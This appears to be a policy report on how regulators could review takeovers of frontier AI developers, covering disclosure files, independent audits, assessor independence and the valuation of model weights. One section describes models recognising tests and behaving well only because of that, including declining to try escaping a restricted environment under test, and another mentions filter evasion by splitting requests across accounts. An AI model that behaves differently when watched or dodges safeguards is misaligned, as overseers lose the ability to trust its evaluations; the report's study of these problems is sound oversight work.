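A regulator needs to know what would make each safeguard stop working. A filter may depend on two engineers who update it, a supplier that screens accounts, and servers the buyer plans to shut down. The seller should list these dependencies and give the most recent measurement of how often harmful requests got through. The regulator could then require the buyer to keep specific people and services in place, which is easier to check than a promise to "maintain safety".

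The incident list should include near misses. Kolt and colleagues point out that public incident databases mostly record actual harm. They propose that developers report near misses, theft or leaks of model weights, and cases where staff did not follow safety procedures or the procedures failed. One of the clearest warnings before the Hugging Face attack was the server crash at OpenAI a week earlier, which a list of harms to outsiders would have omitted.

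### Promises, contracts and staff

The seller should list its promises to governments, customers and the public in their exact words, and name who can change each one. It should also supply earlier versions of those promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) notes that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests. A regulator that read only the final version would not know that xAI had drafted a stricter limit.

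Conditions that a regulator places on the buyer may not bind a partner that already has rights to the developer's models. Microsoft, for example, has had a licence to OpenAI's technology. The developer should tell the regulator who holds a copy of the weights, who can demand one, and which of these rights a change of control would create or end. It should also name any lender that could claim the weights if a loan were not repaid.

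A computing contract can also affect security. If a cloud supplier can end the contract when the developer changes hands, staff may have to move terabytes of weights and rebuild the filters in a few weeks. A buyer with its own data centres may want to move the weights anyway. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report their cloud providers and data centre locations. For a takeover, the regulator would also need to know when the contracts end and how much computing power is reserved for safety tests, because a new owner might prefer to use that power for products.

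For key safety staff, the file should list the work only they know how to do, when their shares pay out and what the buyer has offered them to stay. At xAI, a regulator could have seen from the payout dates that people were free to leave soon after the SpaceX purchase. The regulator does not need everyone's salary, only enough detail to judge whether the people who run the tests and filters have a reason to stay for the first year.

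A regulator may also struggle to find one person who can vouch for all this. Stelling and colleagues found no executive risk officer in eight of the twelve frameworks they studied, and no company had clearly set up a central team to coordinate all its risk work. A regulator could ask the chief executive to sign the file, but the information would still come from several departments that may not have compared their records.

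### The buyer's side

A buyer's safety framework may not cover every danger the seller tests for. METR's December 2025 comparison lists five areas for Google DeepMind: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models. Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks. If a company with Meta's framework bought one with Google DeepMind's and applied its own rules, the seller's thresholds for manipulation and automated research would no longer apply.

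The buyer's security level matters as much as the seller's once the weights move or the networks connect. A well-protected buyer could raise a start-up's security from level 2 to level 3, and a careless one could lower it, so the buyer should say where it will keep the weights and how many of its staff will have access to them. It should also name the products it plans to build, because a model that answers customers' questions under close monitoring may need stronger safeguards if the buyer wants it to control software or machines.

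The regulator should ask who will decide on releases, who the safety team will report to, and what budget and computing power that team will have. Buyers may truthfully reply that they haven't decided, partly because competition law limits how far merging companies can coordinate before closing. In that case the regulator could ask the buyer to keep the seller's arrangements for, say, six months and to give notice before changing them, because someone could check whether the buyer had complied.

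### What developers already publish

A regulator could learn little of this from safety frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues' grades show. They scored the same twelve frameworks as METR from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall score gives equal weight to four groups of criteria. Anthropic scored 34% overall, with 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance.

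That was the highest score. OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. Nvidia, xAI and Cohere were all involved in takeovers in 2026. Nvidia and xAI each got 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so developers could publish much more just by doing what others already do.

Some of the detailed scores match items in the file. For measures to protect the weights, Amazon scored 74% with nearly three pages of description, while xAI and Naver scored zero. For sharing test results, Anthropic scored 77%, and OpenAI and Microsoft 64%. None of the twelve set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed, or promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

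Stelling and colleagues graded only the companies' frameworks, so the scores don't measure how safe the companies are. A company with good security and a vague document would score badly. The grading also required judgement, and the graders' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

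Even a framework with a perfect score would omit most of the information a regulator needs. It would describe what the developer intends to do, but a regulator reviewing a deal also needs to know whether a model has already crossed a threshold. Developers often publish test results for released models in separate reports, and the laws described earlier require some developers to report serious incidents. But they have little reason to publish a list of unreleased checkpoints, the location of every copy or the date when the safety team's shares pay out, and some of this information would help thieves.

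### Why a seller might hold back

Kolt and colleagues note that developers may avoid reporting because it could expose trade secrets, damage their reputation or give people grounds to sue. A sale adds another reason, because bad news can lower the price. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage developers from testing thoroughly. A company expecting to sell itself could postpone a difficult test until after closing.

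One proposal would give legal protection to information that developers report in good faith and penalize negligent or deliberate misreporting. In a takeover, the regulator could also attach conditions to the deal if an important test were missing, so that the seller would gain nothing by postponing the test. These measures would not catch honest mistakes, and an assessor would still have to check the most important entries.

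A leak of the file would also be dangerous, because thieves could learn from it where the weights are and which defences are weak. Kolt and colleagues therefore want any government body that receives such reports to be able to protect them. A regulator could reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive entries at the developer's offices and keeping only a summary.

### A completed file for Larkfield

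Larkfield, the fictional developer from the first section, has agreed to sell all its shares to a large cloud company. Four weeks before closing, the two companies submit this file.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models and checkpoints | One released model. One unreleased checkpoint of the next model, saved before refusal training. |
| Copies and access | Two copies of each weights file, both in one data centre. 40 people can reach the checkpoint. Larkfield claims level 3 security for weights and level 2 for know-how. |
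| Dangerous-capability results | Released model well below every threshold. Checkpoint close to the cyberattack threshold in early tests. Full tests half finished, with six weeks to go. |
| Safeguards | Filters on Larkfield's servers, maintained by four engineers. No outside suppliers. |
| Incidents and open faults | One stolen password in March, which gave no access to weights. No open faults. |
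| Safety promises | A published framework with a halting condition, which the board can revise. No separate promises to governments or customers. |
| Outside parties' rights | No outside party has a copy of the weights or a right to one. |
| Computing contracts | 14 months left. The supplier cannot end the contract because of the sale. |
| Key safety staff | 25 people, all offered a bonus for staying a year. |
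| Buyer's framework and security | Similar cyberattack threshold. Claims level 3 for its own models. |
| Buyer's intended uses | Will sell the released model through its own cloud service, with its own filters. |
| Buyer's plans for the safety team | Will keep the team together under its head of product. |
| **Buyer's plans for access** | **Will connect the two networks three days after closing. This will let 860 more people reach the checkpoint.** |

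Without the last entry, the regulator would probably clear the deal. Larkfield's next model is a concern, but only 40 people have access to it and the tests will finish soon. The buyer's framework and security look about as good as Larkfield's.

The last entry changes the decision because the tests were not due to finish until two weeks after closing. By then, 900 people would already have had access to a checkpoint that might be able to help with serious cyberattacks and had not been trained to refuse. The regulator could let the deal close on time but require the buyer to keep the checkpoint on a separate network, open only to the original 40 people, until the regulator had seen the full test results. If the tests had already shown that the checkpoint was well below the threshold, the same network plan might not have justified a condition.

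The regulator could not have predicted everything that went wrong at Larkfield from the file. All 25 members of the safety team had an offer to stay, but nine resigned within a month. The regulator would have had a better warning if the companies had also reported how many had accepted the offer, and whether the two designers of the cyber tests were among them.

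## How an independent assessor could test the developer's claims

Some entries in a file like Larkfield's are easy to check. For example, an assessor can count the people with access to a checkpoint from a list of accounts. But testing whether the checkpoint could help with a serious cyberattack may take months and still end in a judgement rather than a definite answer. A merger review can be as short as 30 days, so the assessor has to choose what to test and state how sure she is of each answer.

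Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give probably the fullest account of how outsiders could test a developer's claims, though they wrote about routine audits rather than takeovers. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain business if audits became compulsory.

### Fixing the claims

An assessor can test whether only 40 people can read the unreleased checkpoint, or whether the filters stop at least 99% of requests for attack code, but not whether Larkfield "takes security seriously". Each claim should specify a model, a date and the evidence that would prove it wrong. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust the pass mark afterwards.

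If an assessor tests a badly chosen set of claims, the report can be accurate but misleading. Brundage and colleagues describe auditors who examine a company's safest product but not a riskier research model, or who test a model in one configuration shortly before the company changes its filters. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system, and a company may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly.

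A takeover makes the problem of changing configurations worse because the buyer already plans to change them. Larkfield's buyer wants to sell the released model through its own cloud service, with its own filters. An assessor who tested the model only with Larkfield's filters would learn little about how it would behave in that service, so the assessor needs to test it with both sets of filters.

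### Checking documents against systems

The kind of access an assessor gets limits what she can conclude. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, use four categories of information:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and policies, which show what the company intends.
- **Procedural:** operating procedures and system documentation, which show how it means to carry out those intentions.
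- **Operational:** interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, which show what staff actually do.
- **Technical:** logs, test results, infrastructure settings and the weights themselves, which give direct evidence about models and systems.

An assessor who lacks operational information can judge only whether a safeguard is sensibly designed, and one who lacks technical information can say almost nothing about the models. Structural information is the easiest for a seller to hand over, since much of it is nearly public, but it is the weakest evidence of what the company does in practice. Gomez and colleagues note that before hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had risk registers and incident policies on paper but had left known flaws unrepaired.

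The assessor should therefore compare the documents with records the company keeps for other reasons. She can check Larkfield's list of models against its storage system, and the 40 names against the accounts that can open the checkpoint. If a weights file is in storage but not on the list, the omission may be an oversight, but Larkfield would have to explain it.

An assessor could also, in principle, use computing bills to find a training run that the seller left out. But Brundage and colleagues consider it hard to account for all of a developer's computing power, and expect auditors in shorter engagements to take the company's word for it. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

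### Interviewing staff

Interviews can show where practice differs from the documents. For example, the engineer who maintains a filter knows how often someone switches it off to fix a customer's problem. The assessor should choose whom to interview, because the seller could otherwise pick staff who will give favorable answers, and should speak to them without their managers present.

Staff may keep quiet during a takeover because they own shares that pay out at closing, fear for their jobs, or could soon report to a manager who works for the buyer. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former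 colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, employees who don't know what they may tell an assessor will say as little as possible. Before the first interview, the access agreement should specify in writing what they may disclose and forbid both the developer and the buyer from punishing anyone for answering. The buyer should be included because it will control promotions and redundancies after closing.

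### Repeating a sample of tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, divides third-party work into three kinds. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own assessment by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods, or following the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. In robustness work, they use their own methods, including attempts to bypass the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff for the developer's own tests.

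Confirmation is the quickest of the three approaches before a takeover, because the tests already exist. Robustness work is more likely to find a danger that the developer never looked for. Supplementation helps the developer without checking its claims. An expert who designed Larkfield's cyber tests in the spring should not grade them in the autumn.

The Forum says that assessors usually rerun only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. At Larkfield, those are the checkpoint's cyber tests. To rerun them, the assessor would need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The scores would still vary somewhat because these models don't always give the same answer twice.

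A review of the test methods can catch errors that a rerun would repeat. For example, a cyber test may reward skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network. But someone who reads only the test design won't notice if a software fault spoiled half the runs, so the assessor should combine a review with a small rerun.

The Forum would give assessors only the minimum information necessary, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough access to stop relying on the company's statements. Each extra person with access is a security risk, but restricting access limits what the assessor can conclude. In a takeover, the Forum's rule would work badly if the seller decided what was necessary.

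### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose the assessor sends 300 independently chosen requests for attack code through Larkfield's filters, and the filters stop every one. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of the filters stopping all 300 would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%.

After *n* trials without a failure, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is close to 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

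A 1% failure rate may still be too high, because an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Whether that matters depends on how quickly Larkfield notices and blocks someone who keeps trying, so the assessor should test the account monitoring as well as the filter.

The calculation also requires the 300 trials to be independent. If the assessor wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, the filter might treat all ten versions alike. She would then learn little more than she would from 30 trials, and 30 trials with no failures give an upper limit of 9.5%.

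The limit applies only to requests like those in the sample, so it does not cover an attacker who writes in another language or splits the job into harmless-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts. Brundage and colleagues note that researchers demonstrated this splitting before investigators found people using it in practice.

In tests of dangerous abilities, one working attack proves that the model can produce one, but 300 failures may only mean that the testers didn't know how to elicit the ability. An assessor should therefore ask how hard the testers tried before counting their results.

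### When the model recognises the test

The formula assumes that a system behaves the same way under test as in use. This is usually true of a simple filter but may not be true of a language model. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

Suppose the assessor is testing the checkpoint's own behaviour instead of a filter. She gives it 300 chances to break out of a restricted environment, and it never tries. If it recognised 240 of these trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 60 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper limit on the rate of attempts is then 4.9%, not the 1% she would calculate from all 300. She wouldn't know how many trials the checkpoint had recognised, or which ones.

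If the model recognised every trial as a test, the results would put no bound on how it behaves outside testing. Running 3,000 trials would not help, because more trials reduce the effect of chance but not the difference between a test and real use.

To check whether the model recognises when it is being tested, the assessor can read its written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, build trials from records of real work, or examine activity inside the model. None of these methods is conclusive, since a model can recognise a test without writing it down. If her report gives the 1% figure, it should also state the assumption behind it.

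Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem among three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. The others are that some of the worst risks may arise when a developer uses a model internally, long before release, and that much depends on the controls around the model. The attack on Hugging Face came from experimental models inside OpenAI, so a test of a finished product could not have caught it.

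### Inspecting weight security

An assessor can test a developer's ordinary computer security with penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission and have worked for banks and software companies for decades. Brundage and colleagues find that checks designed for AI developers, such as tests of how well a company protects its model weights, are much less mature.

At Larkfield, the testers could start with an ordinary employee's account and try to copy a dummy file as large as the weights. They would see whether an alarm went off, how much data left the building and how long the security staff took to respond. They could also look for copies of the weights that are missing from the seller's list.

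Larkfield claims level 3 on RAND's scale, which should stop a ten-person criminal group working for months. Two testers would disprove the claim by getting the dummy file out in a week, but their failure wouldn't confirm it, because real attackers would have more people and time. If the testers fail, the report should say that the expected defences exist and that a short attack failed.

### Four levels of assurance

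Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. They stress that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; company statements; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents and safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
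| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; incident and decision records; staff from several departments | Careless practice; selective reporting of tests; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights, training data and detailed logs; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
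| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

An auditor working at AAL-1 might conclude that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, she might say that she had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The AAL-2 conclusion is stronger because it relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself.

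In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an assessment in a large takeover. A $600,000 AAL-1 audit would have cost less than 0.01% of what AMD paid for World Labs. Time is scarcer, and an assessor with 30 days could reach AAL-1 at best.

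An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, as a seller does when its price depends on good news. A short assessment at this level can catch honest mistakes, but a regulator should not rely on it to protect against a dishonest seller.

A single level for the whole report would also hide large differences between its findings. On day 30, an assessor can be almost certain that 40 accounts have access to the checkpoint but quite unsure whether it is below the cyber threshold. She should state her confidence in each claim, alongside the scope, exclusions and reasoning that Brundage and colleagues want in every audit report.

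They also want each finding to lapse when the conditions behind it change. A takeover changes some of those conditions on closing day or soon after. The finding about 40 accounts would lapse as soon as the buyer connected the two networks, unless the regulator had made keeping the old arrangement a condition of the deal.

### What outside assessors have seen so far

Most outside evaluators in 2025 had the same access as ordinary customers, but a few had more. In the deepest arrangements that Brundage and colleagues knew of, evaluators could question a model and read its written reasoning, try versions without refusal training, see some private documents and interview one member of staff. They rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. They also lost time to low query limits and to developers updating a model mid-test.

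Two cases from that year show how an assessor can work with partial access. Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for a limited time and at a limited rate. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

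In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the final one and a "railfree" one that presumably lacked some safeguards. It also provided the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. A regulator could not rely on a takeover report that needed the seller's approval. The seller should be able to correct errors of fact and ask for secrets to be removed from any public version, but the regulator should receive the full text.

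Access widened in the autumn, after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks.

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have six people on the work for four months. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

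These arrangements are probably closer to AAL-2 than anything evaluators had in 2025. But they are voluntary, so a new owner could decline to renew them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. None of the arrangements began because of a takeover, so no one has yet shown that an assessor can get comparable access while two companies are hurrying to close a deal.

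### Thirty days at Larkfield

Suppose a regulator appoints an assessor for Larkfield on the day it receives the file and gives her a small team and 30 days.

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Sign confidentiality terms, fix the claims and pass marks, and set up access |
| 3–9 | Compare the lists of models, copies and accounts with storage and login records |
| 6–14 | Interview 12 Larkfield employees of the assessor's choice, and the buyer's heads of security and product |
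| 7–20 | Rerun the completed cyber tests that came closest to the threshold, and send 300 harmful requests through each company's filters |
| 8–20 | Inspect the storage of the weights and try to copy the dummy file |
| 21–26 | Write a draft and let both companies correct factual errors |
| 27–30 | Deliver the full report to the regulator |

This schedule has no spare time, so if Larkfield takes ten days to set up accounts, only a few days will remain for the reruns. The assessor should report such delays, since a seller could otherwise avoid an unwelcome finding by causing them. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would let a developer release a model if the government evaluator missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, suggests a time-limited extension instead, which a regulator could also allow in a takeover.

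Even without delays, the assessor has to leave out some of the most useful work. Larkfield's own cyber tests will finish almost two weeks after her deadline. She can't study the checkpoint's inner workings in any depth, rule out a hidden training run, or watch how the safety team behaves when a product launch is at stake. She would probably report that the inventory was accurate, that the filters passed a modest test, and that nobody yet knew whether the checkpoint was below the threshold. The last finding would still help the regulator, because it supports keeping the checkpoint on a separate network.

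If the developer were audited regularly, the contracts and security checks would already be in place, and an earlier auditor would have reviewed the test methods. The assessor could then spend most of the month on what had changed since the last audit and on the buyer's plans.

An internal audit department, whose staff work for the company but report to its board, could supply some of the evidence. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Findings about models go out of date fastest, because developers release major models roughly every 110 days and attackers keep finding new methods. Findings about governance last longest, so a six-month-old audit of who can halt a release may still be accurate when a deal comes up.

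Internal auditors could not do all this after the deal was announced. Gomez and colleagues allow six to eight weeks for a rapid review, and even that provides only limited assurance. Internal auditors also work for the seller, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to vouch for a company to outsiders. The assessor can use the auditors' work to decide where to look, but should recheck a sample of it herself.

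Companies often take longer than 30 days to close a deal. An assessor with four months, as Apollo Research has at OpenAI, could wait for the full cyber tests and might reach AAL-2 on the most important claims.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The usual worry about auditors is that the company they examine also pays them. In a takeover, the buyer can't easily correct for this, because both companies usually want the deal to close by the time they sign it. An assessor who hopes for more work from either company has a reason not to delay the deal.

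Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic chose, shows how hard it is to avoid such ties. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic wrote in its October update that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Even if Accenture does careful work, its commercial ties give outsiders a reason to doubt a favourable report.

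An assessor's ownership can also change. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work, and Nvidia, which trains its own models, has agreed to buy Hugging Face. If that deal closes, a competitor could own one of Anthropic's evaluators. A regulator should therefore check who owns the assessor and who is about to buy it.

Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and audit firms to avoid depending on any one client. In other fields, a firm can count as too dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its fees. That limit would be hard to meet in AI because there are few possible clients. Brundage and colleagues also discuss having insurers, regulators or an industry levy pay for audits, but find too little evidence to recommend one of these options.

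For a takeover, the simplest arrangement is probably for the regulator to choose the assessor and bill the companies, as California's attorney general can do with experts who review hospital sales. The companies could object to an assessor who worked for a competitor, but they couldn't pick a lenient one.

Competent assessors are scarce, however they are paid. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation at the specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Few of them understand both AI testing and a field such as biological weapons, so a lead assessor would have to assemble a team from several organisations. Former employees of AI companies are among the most knowledgeable candidates, but they often own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would let them do narrow technical tasks if they disclosed the shares and worked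 under a lead auditor who had no such conflict of interest.

Khan questions whether a new profession is necessary. She argues that because the United States has about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments, perhaps sooner and more independently. Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. Takeovers of frontier developers are rare, which favours Khan's view. But they also happen without warning, and a government team would need enough other work between takeovers to keep its skills current.

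### Keeping secrets from the buyer

The assessor will see things that the buyer must not see unless the deal closes, such as training methods and details of unreleased models. Merging companies already protect such information by putting sensitive files in a "clean room", an isolated place for examining them. Only a "clean team" has access, and its members take no part in decisions that the information could influence.

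At Larkfield, the assessor could work on monitored laptops at the company's offices. As with the seller's file, only the regulator would get her full report. The buyer would learn that the checkpoint was close to the cyber threshold and needed a separate network, but not how Larkfield had trained it.

Sharing assessors between developers creates a similar risk. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which helps it compare their practices, but each company has to trust it not to pass secrets to the other. An assessor could assign different people to each developer, though with so few experts this may not always be possible.

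The assessor also needs to keep her test questions secret, because developers who see them can train a model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. In a share purchase, the buyer would soon own Larkfield's server logs, which could contain every question she had asked. She would need either the same promise from the buyer or a test environment that neither company could read. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried out such an environment, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

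## How model weights are valued

A safety assessor doesn't need to know what a model is worth. If 900 people are about to gain access to Larkfield's untested checkpoint, the case for keeping it on a separate network is the same whether it would sell for $50 million or $500 million. But public bodies sometimes need a price for other reasons, and the calculations used to estimate it also show what a delay would cost the companies.

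An attorney general needs a price to judge whether a charity is getting a fair return, as in the dispute over the OpenAI nonprofit's stake. A bankruptcy court needs one to judge whether a bid is fair to creditors. A government that took over a model's weights would have to pay for them, because the US Constitution requires just compensation, which courts usually set at market value. A temporary hold would require payment less often. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

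The price can also determine whether a deal reaches the $134 million threshold for a US merger filing. If the two sides have not fixed a price for the weights, for example because the buyer will pay a share of future revenue, the buyer's board has to estimate their fair market value in good faith. Different reasonable methods can put the same model above or below the threshold.

Valuers can base an asset's value on what it would cost to rebuild, what it will earn, or what buyers have paid for similar assets. *International Valuation Standards* (2024), a rulebook used in many countries, covers all three approaches.

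### The cost of building an equal model

Copying a weights file costs almost nothing, so the cost approach measures the cost of training a model. Grant Thornton's *Intangible assets in a business combination* (2013), a guide for accountants, lists two versions. Reproduction cost is the cost of making the same asset again, and replacement cost is what it would cost today to build one of equal ability. Replacement cost is more useful for AI models because a developer would not choose to train an old model again with outdated methods.

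If a model originally cost *K*, and the cost of equal ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

replacement cost = *K* / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

Suppose Larkfield spent $300 million on its released model. If the cost of building an equally capable model falls threefold a year, a competitor could match Larkfield's a year later for $100 million, or for $50 million if the cost falls sixfold.

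Probably the best-known estimate of this fall comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months across models from 2012 to 2023. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, which would put Larkfield's replacement cost at $106 million. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, which would put the cost between $57 million and $166 million.

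Later estimates are mostly higher. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that the fall was about fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from many tests and found somewhat faster progress than earlier work. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the gains since 2012 came from methods that help large models much more than small ones, so a single rate could be badly wrong for a particular model.

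These studies mainly measure computing power, which is only part of the cost of developing a model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts research staff at 29% to 49% of development costs for the leading models it examined. If staff made up 40% of Larkfield's $300 million and only the other costs fell threefold, a replacement would cost $180 million instead of $100 million. A competitor might need fewer researchers than Larkfield did, since it would already know that such a model could be built.

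### Income from the weights

The income approach values the weights by the money they will bring in. A developer also needs servers, staff, a brand and customer relationships to earn that money, so the valuer deducts running costs and a fair return on each of these other assets. The remainder is the weights' excess earnings. Valuers call the deductions for other assets contributory asset charges, and *Exposure Draft EVS IA 2026* (2026), a draft valuation standard for intangible assets, covers them in a separate section.

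Suppose customers pay Larkfield $150 million a month for its model. Running the model costs $70 million, and the charges for other assets come to $40 million, which leaves excess earnings of $40 million. Call this amount *C*, let *r* be the monthly discount rate, and let *d* be the share by which earnings shrink each month as better models appear. If the first payment arrives in a month, the value is:

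*C*/(1 + *r*) + *C*(1 − *d*)/(1 + *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *C*(1 − *d*)<sup>2</sup>/(1 + *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *C*/(*r* + *d*)

At a discount rate of 2%, Larkfield's model is worth about $333 million with a decline of 10% and about $182 million with a decline of 20%.

The discount rate and the decline have the same effect in this formula, so a valuer can easily count one risk twice. If she expects competitors to cut earnings by 10% a month and adds 10 points to the discount rate for the same reason, the value also drops to $182 million. IVAS's Singapore guidance, *Valuation of Intangible Assets*, lets valuers allow for risk in the earnings, the discount rate or the asset's expected life, but cautions them to keep these choices consistent.

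The charge for computing power is especially hard to set. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats the trained model and the brand as the scarce assets, because anyone can rent broadly similar chips. On that view, competition holds down the return on the chips, and most of the profit comes from the model. This is an assumption about a mature market, not a measurement of today's profits.

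Recent contracts suggest that computing power is scarcer than this. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing power until May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. Morningstar takes this as a sign that the servers are worth a lot regardless of which models run on them. If Larkfield's servers could earn an extra $10 million a month from another tenant, the valuer should raise the charge for them by that amount. The excess earnings would then fall to $30 million a month and the weights' value to $250 million, even though the model was unchanged.

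Two other income methods avoid some of these deductions. In the relief-from-royalty method, the valuer estimates what the owner would pay to license the asset if it did not own it. A royalty of 20% on Larkfield's $150 million of monthly revenue would be $30 million a month, which also gives a value of $250 million. But frontier weights have no established royalty rate, and a rate of 10% would halve the result.

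In the with-and-without method, the valuer forecasts the whole business twice, once with the asset and once without it. If Larkfield would be worth $900 million with its own model and $700 million using the best freely available one, its weights add $200 million. This method is probably best when the valuer can make both forecasts, because it directly measures what the weights add. It also requires her to consider what Larkfield would use instead.

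The cost and income figures for Larkfield's model differ partly because building a model takes time. Suppose a buyer could build an equivalent model for $100 million but would need six months, and would lose about $176 million of earnings while it waited. It would be better off buying Larkfield's weights at any price below about $276 million, but a valuation based only on the cost of building would come to $100 million.

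### What a three-month hold costs

Suppose a regulator stops Larkfield from selling access to its model for three months, and Larkfield never recovers those months' earnings. The model's value falls from $333 million to about $229 million. The valuer calculates this by multiplying the original value by ((1 − *d*)/(1 + *r*))<sup>3</sup>, because the remaining earnings start three months later and competitors have kept improving in the meantime.

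| Monthly decline in earnings | Value without a hold | Value with a three-month hold | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $571 million | $462 million | 19% |
| 10% | $333 million | $229 million | 31% |
| 20% | $182 million | $88 million | 52% |

The dollar loss is similar in each case, between $94 million and $110 million, because it is roughly three months of earnings. The share of the model's value lost varies much more. An owner that expects its model to be out of date within a year therefore has good reason to oppose a three-month hold, even if the regulator considers that short.

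Most of the loss comes from the competitors' progress. If the model could start three months late and still earn $40 million in its first month, the delay would cost only about $19 million. A developer that keeps improving the model during the hold might recover some of the difference.

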